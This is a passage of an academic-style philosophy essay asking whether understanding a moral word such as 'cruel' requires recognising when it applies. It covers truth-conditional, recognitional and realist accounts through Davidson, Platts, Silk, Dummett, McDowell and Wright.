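# Does Understanding a Moral Word Require Being Able to Recognise When It Applies?

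## What the question asks

Philosophers of language and ethics disagree about what it takes to understand a moral word such as "cruel" or "wrong". Fluent speakers often misjudge whether such a word applies, and occasionally they cannot tell at all. The dispute is over how much a person can fail in these ways and still count as a competent speaker, someone who understands the word well enough to mean what other speakers mean by it.

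Suppose a farmer talks about cruelty to people just as his neighbours do. He calls a father cruel for mocking his son's stammer, but he doesn't call a dentist cruel for drilling a tooth. However, he never uses the word for anything done to an animal. When a man beats a tethered dog for amusement, the neighbours call it cruel. The farmer knows that dogs feel pain, but he sincerely cannot see why anyone would describe the beating that way. The word seems as out of place to him as it would if someone called the weather cruel and meant it literally.

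He may understand the word and be mistaken about the dog, or he may mean something narrower by it, roughly "cruel to people", so that what he says is true in his own sense. If he is mistaken, he and his neighbours disagree about the beating, and somebody is wrong. If he means something narrower, they are using the word in different senses, and explaining what each of them means might help more than arguing. One could also say that he only partly understands the word. The story so far doesn't show which of these descriptions is right.

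The two descriptions differ over the extension of the farmer's word, which is the set of things the word is true of, whether or not anyone has noticed. If he means what his neighbours mean, and they are right about the dog, then his word applies to the beating and he has failed to notice. If he means something narrower, his word does not apply to the beating, so he has not missed anything.

A sentence's truth-condition is what has to be so for the sentence to be true. Silk (2013), in *Truth Conditions and the Meanings of Ethical Terms*, uses the example "The diamond is inside the box". Someone who understands this sentence will know that it is true if shown a picture of the diamond in the box, and false if shown a picture of the diamond somewhere else. If the box is real and the lid is shut, she still knows what would make the sentence true but cannot tell whether it is true. This does not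 show that she lacks a recognitional capacity, which is only the ability to tell, in suitable circumstances, whether a word applies to a case. A shut lid is not a suitable circumstance. The farmer, by contrast, can see the dog, the stick and the man's grin, and he still does not judge that the word applies. With moral words, a speaker can have all the ordinary facts in view and still return the wrong verdict, where a verdict is a particular judgement that a moral word does or does not apply to a case.

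Philosophers call "wrong", "good" and "ought" thin terms, because they mainly evaluate, and "cruel", "kind" and "selfish" thick terms, because they both evaluate and describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) and uses "selfish" to explain the contrast. Many bad acts are not selfish, because a selfish act must also involve putting oneself ahead of others to some significant degree. "Cruel" presumably has similar descriptive content, something to do with suffering and with indifference to it or pleasure in it. Philosophers dispute where to draw the line between thick and thin terms, and even whether evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning or only something that speakers usually convey by using it. Laskowski and Finlay, in *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*, list "cruel"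 among the contested examples of a normative concept and keep mostly to safer ones like "wrong" and "reason".

The difference matters in the farmer's case. Because "cruel" describes as well as evaluates, it is easy to imagine that he has learned a slightly different description, "causing people needless suffering" rather than his neighbours' "causing needless suffering". This explanation is much less natural for "wrong". If a man never called the mistreatment of animals wrong, most listeners would think he had a bad moral view, and few would suspect that he meant something different by the word.

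### Word, concept and property

There are three things to ask about the farmer: whether he understands the word "cruel", whether he possesses the concept of cruelty, and whether he refers to the property of cruelty when he speaks. On a view that Laskowski and Finlay describe as common, these are connected because a word has a concept as its conventional meaning, and the concept picks out something in the world. In *Conjuring Ethics from Words*, McKeown-Green, Pettigrove and Webster (2012) complain that writers on the nature of morality often infer one from another without giving any reason.

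Their examples show that someone can have a concept without having a word for it. A New Zealander learning the American word "soda" already has the concept, since at home she calls it a fizzy drink. "Drugstore" is harder. A drugstore is a bit like a chemist's, a corner shop and an off-licence, and she will probably have to visit a few to form the concept before she can master the word. Creatures with no expression for "person" could also have the concept, telling people from other things and treating them differently. So what people do, as well as what they say, is evidence about their concepts. For example, the traffic lights at which a driver stops are evidence about what the driver regards as red.

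In a variant of the story, the farmer winces at the beating, takes the stick away and refuses ever to sell the man another dog, but still thinks "cruel" is the wrong word for what the man did. He then seems to have the concept and to have merely learnt too narrow a meaning for the English word. In the original story he reacts in none of these ways, so his failure may go deeper than vocabulary.

Reference is separable from both. Laskowski and Finlay recall the old example of Venus, which people can pick out with two different concepts, as the morning star or as the evening star. Perhaps the farmer and his neighbours likewise refer to a single property while thinking of it differently. Referring to a property, or understanding a word for it, also doesn't obviously require knowing much about it. Silk separates the meaning of "wrong" from the ethical question of which property all and only wrong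 actions share, and from the metaphysical question of what makes those actions wrong. On Silk's view, a speaker can understand "wrong" without having an answer to either question.

The word "concept" is also hard to pin down because philosophers disagree about what concepts are. McKeown-Green and colleagues note that some take a concept to be a mental representation or part of one, others a set of abilities to discriminate things and draw inferences, and others something like a Fregean sense (after the logician Gottlob Frege), which is roughly a way of thinking of a thing. Anyone who defines concepts as abilities has answered much of the question about recognition before considering the farmer's case. Possessing a concept may also not amount to understanding it. Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, allows that someone who rejects a truth guaranteed by the concepts themselves may either lack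 those concepts or have them but not understand them well enough. It seems safer to ask the question about the word and let each theory supply its own account of concepts.

### How much recognition

If understanding "cruel" requires some ability to recognise cruelty, it matters a good deal how much ability it requires, and writers on the subject do not always specify this.

At the demanding end, a speaker has to get nearly all cases right. Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, calls this ability "sorting", or dividing things into those a concept applies to and those it does not. He thinks it is a mistake to make sorting a condition of having a concept, but that most twentieth-century philosophers made some such mistake and cognitive psychologists still routinely do. Even the philosophers he opposes do not require sorting for every concept. They might require it for "red", so that a colour-blind person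 might lack the concept, but nobody expects a speaker to pick out instances of "and". If "cruel" is like "red" in this respect, the farmer presumably fails, though how badly depends on how one counts. He is wrong about every animal in the county, but if most of the village's talk of cruelty is about people, he agrees with his neighbours nearly every time the word comes up.

A more lenient requirement covers central cases only. A competent speaker may then be unsure whether boxing matches or very strict parents are cruel, but not whether torture is. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau defend a similar view. They argue that some truths, which they call moral fixed points, mark the boundaries of moral thought, so that nobody could think competently about morality while rejecting them. *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points* gives as examples that it is wrong, other things being equal, to humiliate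 people simply for pleasure, or to slaughter a fellow person for recreation. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say one mark of such truths is that competent speakers find denials of them bewildering. These truths are general principles about "wrong" rather than verdicts about "cruel", but the requirement is easy enough to extend to such verdicts.

Whether the farmer meets this requirement depends on whether beating a dog for fun is a central case of cruelty, and the choice of examples can settle that without anyone noticing. He would agree at once that slaughtering a person is cruel. But the stock example in Laskowski and Finlay is inflicting suffering on the innocent for fun, and he fails on that example if dogs count among the innocent. Prototype theory, which they also describe, is one account of how a speaker could get the central cases right and others wrong. On that theory, a speaker has an exemplar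 in mind and applies the concept to whatever is sufficiently like it. They find this more plausible for "cruel" than for "wrong". The farmer and his neighbours could share an exemplar, such as a jailer tormenting a prisoner, and disagree only about whether a tethered dog is enough like a prisoner.

A still weaker requirement is that a speaker be able to recognise cases in principle. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, hold that someone who possesses a concept, and whose reasoning is unimpaired, can identify what it applies to when given enough information about the world, even without a definition. Their main illustration is "knowledge". Smith believes, with good reason, that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true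 and he is justified in believing it, yet most philosophers who hear the story judge that he does not know it. They can make this judgement even though nobody has produced a definition of knowledge that survives counterexamples.

This ability is significant only if the information leaves out the concept itself and its near-synonyms, because someone who is told that an act was brutal can work out that it was cruel without understanding cruelty. Chalmers and Jackson's main thesis concerns truths about things such as water and life. They explicitly exclude evaluative truths, so applying the idea to "cruel" is a further step. If we do apply it, the farmer's present verdicts settle very little, because what matters is the verdict he would reach if he knew everything relevant about dogs and had thought about it carefully and clearly. We don't know from the story what that verdict would be.

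Last, one can drop the requirement altogether, as Fodor does. He holds that having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as dogs, and not merely as Granny's favourite animals. By this standard, the farmer can have the concept of cruelty so long as he can think about cruelty as such, however poor he is at spotting it. Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, rejects Fodor's general view and takes the concept of water to rest on a capacity to recognise water in normal conditions. But he agrees that a person can have the concept of a water tank without being able to recognise water tanks, because that concept is made up of simpler ones. So even someone who believes in recognitional concepts has to say whether "cruel" is more like "water" or more like "water tank".

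### Whose ability

We have assumed so far that the farmer himself must be able to recognise when the word applies. One could instead require only that somebody in his community can.

A case from Chalmers and Jackson shows the difference, although they use it for another purpose. The astronomer Leverrier uses "Neptune" as a name for whatever planet is disturbing the orbit of Uranus. His wife uses the name knowing only that it belongs to some astronomical object he is looking for. Even if she knew all the facts about planets and orbits, she could not say which planet is Neptune, because she would also need to know what her husband had in mind. Relying on another speaker in this way to settle what one's own word applies to is called deference. If understanding requires recognising central cases, she fails the individual version of the requirement but meets the communal version, provided that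 Leverrier or one of his colleagues can pick the planet out. The same choice between versions arises if the requirement is to recognise nearly all cases, or to be able to recognise them in principle. It disappears only if one follows Fodor and requires no recognition from anybody.

The farmer is an awkward case for the communal version. His neighbours can recognise cruelty to animals, but he shows no sign of taking anyone's word about the dog, whereas Leverrier's wife would presumably take her husband's word about which planet he meant. A defender of the communal version has to say whether the farmer shares in his neighbours' ability simply because he speaks their language, or only if he is willing to let them correct him.

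### Five positions

Philosophers have given five main accounts of what it is to understand a moral word. On the truth-conditional account, a version of which Silk gives, understanding "That was cruel" is knowing what must be the case for it to be true. On the recognitional account, it is at least partly being able to recognise when the sentence is true, or when one would be warranted in asserting it. John McDowell holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody can master the range of things a value word applies to without understanding the evaluative outlook of the people who use it. Externalists about meaning hold that a word's meaning depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community, not only on what is in the speaker's head. On conceptual-role accounts, understanding "cruel" is grasping its part in a pattern of inferences, feelings and decisions, so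 one would want to know what the farmer thinks, feels and does after calling something cruel.

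## Understanding as knowing what would make the sentence true

The best-known version of the truth-conditional account goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who proposed in "Truth and Meaning" (1967) that a theory of truth for a language could serve as a theory of meaning for it. Barry Stroud explains the idea in a chapter of Ortiz-Millán and Cruz Parcero's *Mind, Language and Morality* (2018). Speakers know the conditions under which each indicative sentence they understand would be true. A theory of meaning should describe the structure of their language so that one can derive those conditions for every sentence. For example, "Ripe tomatoes are red" is true if and only if ripe tomatoes are red. It would be odd to deny that English speakers know this, although they learn little from reading it.

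English has no longest sentence, and people constantly understand new sentences, so they cannot have learnt each sentence's truth-conditions separately. Davidson took a method from the logician Alfred Tarski for deriving all these truth-conditions from a finite number of axioms about single words and how they combine.

### Deriving a truth-condition

Suppose that Hobbs is the man who beat the dog, and take the sentence "Hobbs is cruel". Three axioms are enough:

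1. "Hobbs" refers to Hobbs.
2. "Cruel" is true of a thing x if and only if x is cruel.
3. A sentence consisting of a name, "is" and a predicate is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.

By axiom 3, "Hobbs is cruel" is true if and only if "cruel" is true of whatever "Hobbs" refers to. By axiom 1, "Hobbs" refers to Hobbs, so the sentence is true if and only if "cruel" is true of Hobbs. By axiom 2, with Hobbs in place of x, "cruel" is true of Hobbs if and only if Hobbs is cruel. Therefore "Hobbs is cruel" is true if and only if Hobbs is cruel.

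A further axiom for "not" would give the truth-condition of "Hobbs is not cruel", and other axioms would cover the rest of the language. Words like "everyone" need more of Tarski's formal methods, but axiom 2 stays the same wherever "cruel" appears.

The derivation includes no way of telling who is cruel. It has no clause about the dog's cries, Hobbs's grin, or what a sensitive onlooker would think. Someone could know everything in it and have no idea whether Hobbs is cruel.

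The distinction between what makes a sentence true and how people find out whether it is true also has support outside ethics. *Truth-Conditions and Criteria* (1976), a symposium between Roger Scruton and Crispin Wright, includes the example of a universal law about infinitely many things. The law is true only if all of them fit it, which nobody could establish conclusively. People test the law on samples instead, and according to the realist, they understand these as tests of the law only because they already grasp what it would be for the law to be true.

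"Everyone who ever lived was cruel at least once" is a similar case. It is easy to understand, although most of those people left no trace. If it is true, its truth may well be recognition-transcendent, meaning that nobody could ever recognise it. However, the difficulty comes from "everyone" and "ever". A speaker might have learnt "cruel" entirely by recognising cruel people, and understand the sentence by combining that word with the others. So the example shows that we can understand a sentence without being able to recognise that it is true, but it leaves open whether we can understand the word "cruel" without being able to recognise when it applies.

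### Platts on moral words

Mark Platts made the stronger claim about moral language. His *Ways of Meaning* (1979) was mainly an exposition of Davidson's programme, but one chapter extended the programme to ethics. According to Guttenplan's review of *Mind, Language and Morality*, Davidson had no plans for such an extension at the time. Stroud notes that Platts expresses doubts about the extension early in the book but takes up the question properly only in the last chapter, "Moral Reality".

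Platts starts from the general thesis that sentences can be true or false whether or not we can recognise them as such, and that we can know what it would be for a sentence to be true even when we cannot tell whether it is. His account of moral language preserves the view, shared by utilitarians and intuitionists, that moral judgements are true or false. It also preserves the intuitionists' refusal to explain moral terms by giving procedures for applying them or by reducing them to something non-moral. He calls the result "austere" realism. He concludes that a speaker can know what would make a moral sentence true even when telling whether it is true lies beyond "his (present) recognitional capacities".

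The word "present" matters because Platts also thinks that people can, by attending carefully to the world, bring their moral beliefs closer to the truth and become more sensitive to instances of the concepts in those beliefs. A girl might learn "cruel" from cases of hitting and name-calling, then see thirty years later that her uncle's habit of not speaking to his wife for days was cruel as well. On Platts's view, the word applied to those silences all along, and the girl already meant by it what she means as an adult. If its meaning had consisted in the verdicts she could give as a girl, she would now mean something different by it, and it would be hard to say what she had got better at.

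Stroud thinks this expresses well how people actually think about moral assessment, and whatever sense they have of moral progress. It fits how the woman would talk, since she would say that she had not noticed before. That is some evidence for the view, but it is not conclusive, because people can also describe a gradual change in a word's meaning as a discovery. Platts also claims only that a speaker *can* grasp more than she recognises. The girl recognised many cases of cruelty, so her story does not show that someone who recognised none would understand the word, and Platts does not say how many cases a speaker may miss.

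The axioms do not require any moral facts, though this view may seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, an error theorist thinks that moral claims purport to report facts that do not exist. She could accept all three axioms and add that "cruel" is true of nobody. Clark (2013), in *What is the Difference between a Moral Realist and a Moral Anti-realist?*, points out that minimalist accounts of truth let anti-realists call moral statements true without accepting the realist's metaphysics. Platts goes further than the axioms when he says that moral sentences can be true whether or not we can recognise that they are.

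In a later book, *Moral Realities* (1991), Platts considers the complaint that values completely independent of what human beings value and desire are hard to accept. He responds by taking up Hume's comparison of virtue and vice with colours and sounds, though he borrows only the idea that such qualities are dispositions to produce certain responses in certain subjects under certain conditions. This may concede more than he needs to. If cruelty were such a disposition, the girl could fail to recognise it, but it is not obvious that everyone could fail to recognise it under the right conditions. Stroud doubts that Platts had to answer the complaint at all. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong thinks something that would hold even if everyone else, except perhaps the slaves, thought slavery a wonderful idea. In this respect the thought is like the thought that tomatoes are red. Guttenplan agrees,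 and adds that the realism involved is then less rich metaphysically than some had hoped. This modest realism is probably enough to explain how a speaker can understand "cruel" and misapply it.

### Whether the axiom for "cruel" explains anything

Many philosophers thought Davidson's account completely inadequate when it appeared, because it did not explain how speakers know what they know, or how that knowledge leads them to apply their words as they do. Michael Dummett, the most influential of these critics, insisted that a speaker must be able to show her understanding in her use of the language. Axiom 2 seems easy to criticise on these grounds, since a person who does not know what cruelty is will not find out by hearing that "cruel" is true of the cruel.

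The axiom "'cruel' is true of x if and only if x is cruel" seems uninformative partly because it uses the word it is about. "The German word 'grausam' is true of x if and only if x is cruel" has the same form, and it is useful to an English speaker who is learning German. Both axioms state facts about words, but she finds the English one dull because she already knows it.

This doesn't help somebody who has no word for cruelty in any language. A person can know that a sentence like axiom 2 is true without understanding the word it is about. Most people can see from the pattern alone that "crapulous" must be true of x if and only if x is crapulous, but many of them could not say that "crapulous" means sick from drinking too much. To know the fact the sentence states, and not merely that the sentence is true, one must already have the concept. Stroud accepts this, writing that a theory of Davidson's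 kind is not meant to give anyone a way into language from outside and does not explain concepts to people who lack them.

Dummett called a theory of this sort modest. He wanted a "full-blooded" theory, which would also explain what having the concepts consists in. John McDowell replied in "In Defence of Modesty" (1987) that nobody can supply one. A full-blooded theory would have to describe what competent speakers do without using the concept being explained. For "cruel", it might record that speakers make this sound when they see one person strike another and smile. But that record would not show that the speakers were calling anything cruel, and it would fit any number of ways of using the sound in new cases. The theory could instead place the meaning in a state of mind behind the sounds, but Dummett himself rejected that because it would hide meaning from everyone except the speaker.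 McDowell thinks both options rest on the same mistake. People who share a language hear what others are saying in their words, and do not infer it from neutral descriptions of sounds. A theory of meaning can therefore use the concepts it deals with, because it is for people who already have them.

If McDowell is right, axiom 2 is not defective just because nobody could learn from it what cruelty is. Some Davidsonians also doubt that anyone could improve on such axioms for moral words in general. Register (2006), in *Donald Davidson and Moral Realism*, argues that goodness and rightness, like truth, are too complicated for everything about them to follow from a few claims.

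Modesty has a drawback, though. Axiom 2 states what someone knows if he understands "cruel", but not what he has to be able to do to count as knowing it, which is what we want to find out about the farmer. McDowell's argument, if it works, shows that no one can answer this without using moral concepts. It doesn't rule out an answer that uses them.

### Silk's puzzle about necessary truths

Davidson states truth-conditions in sentences. Many other philosophers and linguists represent a truth-condition as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways that things might have been. On this approach, the truth-condition of "Hobbs owns a dog" is the set of worlds in which he owns one, and a speaker understands the sentence if she can sort the worlds correctly. Silk works within this approach, and his puzzle is about two sentences that it seems unable to tell apart:

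- Torturing babies for fun is wrong.
- No more than four colours are needed to colour a map on a plane so that no adjacent regions share a colour.

The four-colour theorem is a mathematical truth, so it holds in every possible world. If torturing babies for fun is wrong, then presumably it is also wrong in every possible world, since it is hard to think of a world where it would be all right. The two sentences then have the same truth-condition, the set of all possible worlds. On this view, a speaker would only have to count either sentence as true in every world to understand it. But the sentences are about different things, and many people who understand the one about babies have never thought about colouring maps.

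Silk considers denying that moral sentences are true or false, but he thinks the drawbacks are too great, and he notes that even present-day successors to emotivism (roughly, the view that moral sentences express feelings) allow that such sentences can be true. Another option is to say that torturing babies for fun is wrong in some possible worlds and not in others, which is hardly more attractive. A third is to accept that the truth-conditions are the same and find the difference elsewhere, for instance in the internal structure of the sentences' contents, where one content has wrongness as a part and the other has maps. Silk sets this reply aside at first to see whether he can distinguish the truth-conditions themselves.

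Silk gives up the assumption that the correct moral standard is built into the meaning of "wrong". Suppose classical utilitarianism is correct, and torturing babies for fun is wrong because it fails to maximise pleasure. Someone who thinks that wrongness consists in failing to perfect oneself would not accept this, even if she knew every non-moral fact. She would be mistaken about ethics, but she would still know what "wrong" means. Silk therefore argues that understanding the sentence "Torturing babies for fun is wrong" consists in knowing which moral standards would make it true. A competent speaker can rule out the standards on which torturing babies for fun is not wrong, whichever standard is correct. The four-colour theorem, by contrast, rules out no moral standards. Silk insists that relativism does not follow. There may be a single correct standard that binds everyone, but discovering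 it is a job for ethics, not the theory of meaning.

Silk says that he is not addressing Davidson's version, but a related difficulty arises for it. Davidson's version seems to avoid the original puzzle because the derivation for the sentence about babies uses an axiom for "wrong", while the one for the theorem uses axioms for "map" and "colour", so the results look nothing alike. But suppose we replace axiom 2 with the axiom that "cruel" is true of x if and only if x is cruel and four colours are enough for any map. The new axiom is true, because the added part is always true. From it we can derive that "Hobbs is cruel" is true if and only if Hobbs is cruel and four colours are enough for any map. This is also true, but nobody who calls Hobbs cruel is talking about maps. McDowell answers such difficulties by requiring a theory of meaning to yield statements that we can use to report what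 speakers are saying. That seems right, but it means that a speaker who understands a sentence knows its truth-condition in suitable terms, and not just some condition that holds in exactly the same cases.

### Whether the farmer is mistaken

On Platts's view, the farmer understands "cruel" but is mistaken about the dog. The word, as he uses it, is true of what Hobbs did, but his sensitivity to cruelty doesn't extend to animals. If he ever comes to see the beating as his neighbours do, he ought to say that he was wrong before, not that he has started using the word in a new sense. It is less clear what would change his mind. Platts recommends careful attention to the world, but the farmer has watched the beating and knows that dogs feel pain. He must lack some other kind of attention, perhaps the kind that would let him see the pain as a reason to stop.

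The possible-worlds version has more trouble accounting for the farmer. He and his neighbours may agree about every non-moral fact, and so agree about which world they live in, but disagree over whether beating a dog for amusement is cruel. If it is cruel, it is presumably cruel in every world. The farmer is then rejecting a claim with the same truth-condition as the four-colour theorem, which is also true in every world. This makes him look confused, when he may only have a bad moral view. If we extend Silk's proposal from "wrong" to "cruel", the farmer and his neighbours can understand each other perfectly and disagree about which moral standard is correct.

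All this assumes that axiom 2 is the right axiom for the farmer's word. The derivations would work equally well with a different axiom, on which "cruel" is true of x if and only if x is cruel to people. Davidson would choose between the two by asking how an interpreter would make best sense of the speaker, and he thinks interpreters must be charitable and take people to be right about most things. A charitable interpreter might well prefer the narrower axiom, since it makes all the farmer's verdicts about animals true. But that axiom would also turn his dispute with his neighbours into a misunderstanding, and it is a further question whether his own usage is enough to determine what his word applies to.

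Following Silk's proposal, one could ask the farmer whether the beating would be cruel if hurting a dog for fun mattered morally just as much as hurting a child for fun. If he says that it would, but that dogs don't matter in that way, he seems to know what would make the sentence true and to reject the standard on which it is true. If he says that calling the beating "cruel" would still be as out of place as calling the weather cruel, even a defender of the truth-conditional account has some reason to think that the farmer means something narrower by the word.

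## Understanding as the ability to recognise when the sentence is true

Dummett wanted a theory of meaning to explain what it is to know a truth-condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett*, he suggested that to understand a sentence is to be able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it.

Dummett took the model for this from mathematics. Nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A realist thinks it might be true just because each of the infinitely many even numbers happens to be such a sum, whether or not there is a proof to find. Intuitionist mathematicians deny this. They think that only a proof could make the conjecture true, so it isn't guaranteed to be either true or false. Dummett spent much of his career asking how far similar reasoning extends to other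 subjects, such as the past and other people's minds. In his last lecture as a professor at Oxford, he said that "No distance at all" was not a credible answer, and that "To the bitter end" was almost as unlikely to be right.

### Learning a sentence and showing that one understands it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) illustrates Dummett's arguments with the sentence "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock". A moral example would be "Socrates was cruel to his wife on their first anniversary". We have no record of the day, and everyone who was there is dead. A realist thinks that the sentence may still be true, and that we understand it by knowing what would make it true.

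Dummett's acquisition argument is about how anyone could have learnt this:

1. Children learn what sentences mean from the way competent speakers use them.
2. Competent speakers assert, deny and withdraw sentences in response to situations they can recognise.
3. So a child can learn from them only to respond in similar ways to situations that she can recognise too.
4. A truth-condition that could obtain without anyone being able to recognise it is not such a situation, so nobody could have taught her to connect the sentence with it.
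5. Therefore, when she understands the sentence, what she has learnt is not a recognition-transcendent truth-condition.

The manifestation argument is about how she could show that she had learnt it:

1. People use sentences to communicate, so nothing in a speaker's understanding of a sentence can stay hidden from everybody else.
2. So whatever she knows in understanding it must be able to show in her use of it.
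3. Her use consists of responses to situations she can recognise.
4. These responses show that she knows what counts for and against the sentence. They do not show that she also knows what it would be for the sentence to be true when nobody could tell.
5. Therefore her understanding does not include this further knowledge.

Dummett defended the first step of the manifestation argument by comparing statements to chess pieces. He thought that a statement's meaning consists solely in its role in communication, just as a bishop's powers consist solely in its role in the game. On this view, if two people agree completely about how to use a statement, they agree about what it means.

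P. F. Strawson, who chaired the 1976 symposium between Scruton and Wright, thought that realists could easily meet the demand in the second step. A rational speaker responds differently to good and poor evidence, and when there can be no evidence she says that we shall never know. According to Strawson, these responses show that she grasps the truth-condition. Wright (1979), in *Strawson on Anti-Realism*, replied that they show only that she knows what counts as evidence. He asks what she could do that a second speaker could not, if the second speaker knew exactly when to assert the sentence, when to deny it and when to say that we shall never know, but knew nothing else about it.

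One might answer that the second speaker doesn't know what he is saying. Suppose he has learnt only to assert "John is in pain" when John writhes and groans, and to deny it when John is sitting comfortably playing cards. Wright agrees that matching words to scenes in this way is not enough. But on his recognitional account, it would be enough if the man also knew what would overturn each of these judgements. For example, writhing justifies the assertion until we find out that John is rehearsing a play. If the man can handle every case of this kind, it would be baffling to insist that he still doesn't know what "John is in pain" means.

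### McDowell's reply and some others

The easiest reply is that we understand the sentence about Socrates by combining words we already know, as we do with "Everyone who ever lived was cruel at least once". This answers the acquisition argument for many sentences, but again it doesn't explain how we came to understand "cruel".

The encyclopedia adds that a child could learn from ordinary uses of "or" that truths can go undetected. For example, the number of dinosaurs that ever lived is a whole number, so either "it was odd" or "it was even" is true, though we will almost certainly never find out which. Moral cases are less clear, because it is not obvious that every unkind remark either is or is not cruel.

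McDowell's reply goes deeper because it applies to single words. Dummett assumes that a child learning "in pain" encounters only evidence of pain, such as groans, and never the pain itself. McDowell holds that we can sometimes see that another person is in pain, and that what we then recognise is what makes "He's in pain" true. A child who learns "in pain" on such occasions forms an idea of a kind of circumstance, and she can understand that other instances may be hidden from her without being shown a hidden one. For the same reason, a speaker who says "He's in pain" when she sees that he is has already shown that she knows what would make the sentence true. Japertas (2012), in *Some Difficulties in the Epistemology of Understanding*, calls McDowell's view "anti-anti-realist".

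Wright would presumably ask what in the speaker's behaviour shows that she has this idea of hidden instances, and not just a skill with the evident ones. McDowell can answer, as he did to the demand for a full-blooded theory, that we have no reason to describe her behaviour without mentioning pain. I find it hard to say who wins this exchange about pain, but McDowell's position seems at least as strong for cruelty, which often happens in plain view. *Unexceptional moral knowledge* takes a similar line in ethics, defending moral realism while emphasising people's capacities to recognise instances of moral properties.

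A realist could also accept the recognitional account of understanding and deny that anything follows about truth. Even if understanding "cruel" consists in recognising cases of cruelty, we need a further principle to conclude that no cruelty could escape recognition. The principle is roughly that a word cannot be true of anything we couldn't recognise using the capacities by which we understand the word. This is a claim about what the world can contain, and an account of understanding does not seem to support it. A moderate realist need only say that, for all we know, there may be recognition-transcendent truths.

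Scruton proposed a different compromise in his symposium with Wright. A realist theory of truth would explain how words combine into sentences, and an account of recognition would explain the individual predicates. On this view, to tell someone what pain is, we have to tell him how we might discover that somebody is in pain, but this need not change the theory of truth. Wright objected that sensitivity to detectable circumstances cannot amount to a grasp of circumstances that may be undetectable. The moderate realist can answer this objection more easily, because she doesn't claim that it does, only that a sentence may be true even when we can't recognise that it is.

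Some psychological experiments also bear on whether understanding always shows in use. Most university students reject the argument "All vehicles have wheels; boats are vehicles; so boats have wheels", apparently because they know the conclusion is false. But the argument is valid, and the psychologist Wim De Neys found signs that students notice this. They take longer over such arguments, feel less confident, and show more arousal in skin measurements. He concluded that they detect the conflict between logic and belief even when they answer wrongly. If so, people can recognise something without showing it in their verdicts. Dummett could reply that hesitation and sweating are also public, so the experiments count mainly against anyone who looks only at what people say.

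### Wright's comparison with comedy

Dummett later softened his view of the past. In one series of lectures he allowed that a statement about the past is true if someone suitably placed could have established it. Socrates's wife was suitably placed on their anniversary. The harder question for ethics is whether she could have been present, thinking clearly and aware of every relevant fact, and still have been unable in principle to tell that he was being cruel.

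Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, compares morality with comedy. An audience can miss a good joke because they are tired or don't know the language, but it seems to make no sense to call a joke funny if human beings could not, even in principle, find it funny. Wright thinks many people would likewise see little sense in the idea that a moral quality could in principle escape "an ordinarily receptive, careful moral thinker". He contrasts this with science, where many people are comfortable with the idea that researchers could follow the best methods faultlessly and still reach incompatible theories.

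Wright reports how things seem to many people but offers little argument that they are right. *Ethics: How Hard Can It Be?* also points out that many people find it strange to think that true moral principles might lie beyond human understanding, whereas there is nothing paradoxical in thinking this of a question in set theory. Anti-realists can explain the difference fairly easily, for example by saying that moral truth depends on us, but realists need another explanation. *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* goes further, arguing that a fact we could never know would have to be of a nature we don't understand, and so could have nothing to do with our moral concepts. This seems too quick. As McDowell's treatment of pain shows, we can understand a kind of fact and still be unable to know a particular fact of that kind.

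Wright allows for exceptions. If moral truth depends on the will of God, people might have no way to find out what God wills. If it depends on social utility, an act may have too many consequences for anyone to calculate. On either view, an act could be wrong although no human could ever tell. These exceptions are more natural for "wrong" than for "cruel". A utilitarian may say that no one can calculate whether a war was wrong, but she would hardly need to add up its effects over a thousand years to see that a guard who starved his prisoners was cruel.

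Roy Sorensen's example of an unknowable obligation, from *Unknowable Obligations* (1995), belongs with the cases of incalculable consequences. You face two buttons. One will save the city of Greensboro, while pushing the other, or doing nothing, will destroy it, and you cannot know which button is which. Sorensen says you ought to push the one that saves the city. If so, there is something you ought to do but cannot know you ought to do. In *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, Sider (1995) takes seriously the opposing principle that an act is obligatory only if its agent can know that it is. This principle has some intuitive support, since someone who guessed wrong would seem to have a good excuse. But people usually need an excuse only when they have failed to do something they ought to have done.

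Either way, the button example doesn't show that a moral quality can escape a careful thinker who has the facts, because you don't know how the buttons are wired. Anyone who could see the wiring would know at once which button to push, just as anyone who opened the box in Silk's example would know whether the diamond was inside.

Vagueness is more troublesome. Suppose a schoolmaster makes one boy stand in the snow for a minute, the next for two minutes, and so on up to three hours. One minute is not cruel, but three hours is. If there is a first cruel case, even a careful observer with all the facts probably cannot know that it is cruel, because she could easily have made the same judgement about the previous boy and been wrong. Someone who wants to avoid unknowable moral truths can plausibly deny that there is a first cruel case, but he then has to explain what happens in the middle of the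 series.

### Superassertibility

If we can in principle recognise every moral truth, it may be possible to explain moral truth in terms of moral justification. But a moral judgement that is justified now may not be true, because later evidence can undermine the justification. For example, a man on a beach who sees a woman pin down a screaming child and hurt the child's hand is justified in calling her cruel. He loses that justification when he gets closer and sees that she is pulling out a fish-hook, but regains it if he then learns that she put the hook there for fun.

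Wright's proposal is that a moral claim is true if its justification eventually becomes permanent in this sense:

> A claim is superassertible if and only if it is justified in some state of information and remains justified in every state that enlarges or improves on that one.

"She was cruel" is superassertible if, once we know about the hook and how it got there, we would still be justified in saying it whatever else we could learn and however much more carefully we thought. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had a related idea, that truth is what would be justified at an ideal limit of enquiry, when all the relevant information is in. Wright avoids relying on such a limit, which may well not exist. On his proposal, a sentence can be superassertible even if enquiry never ends, provided that the justification survives.

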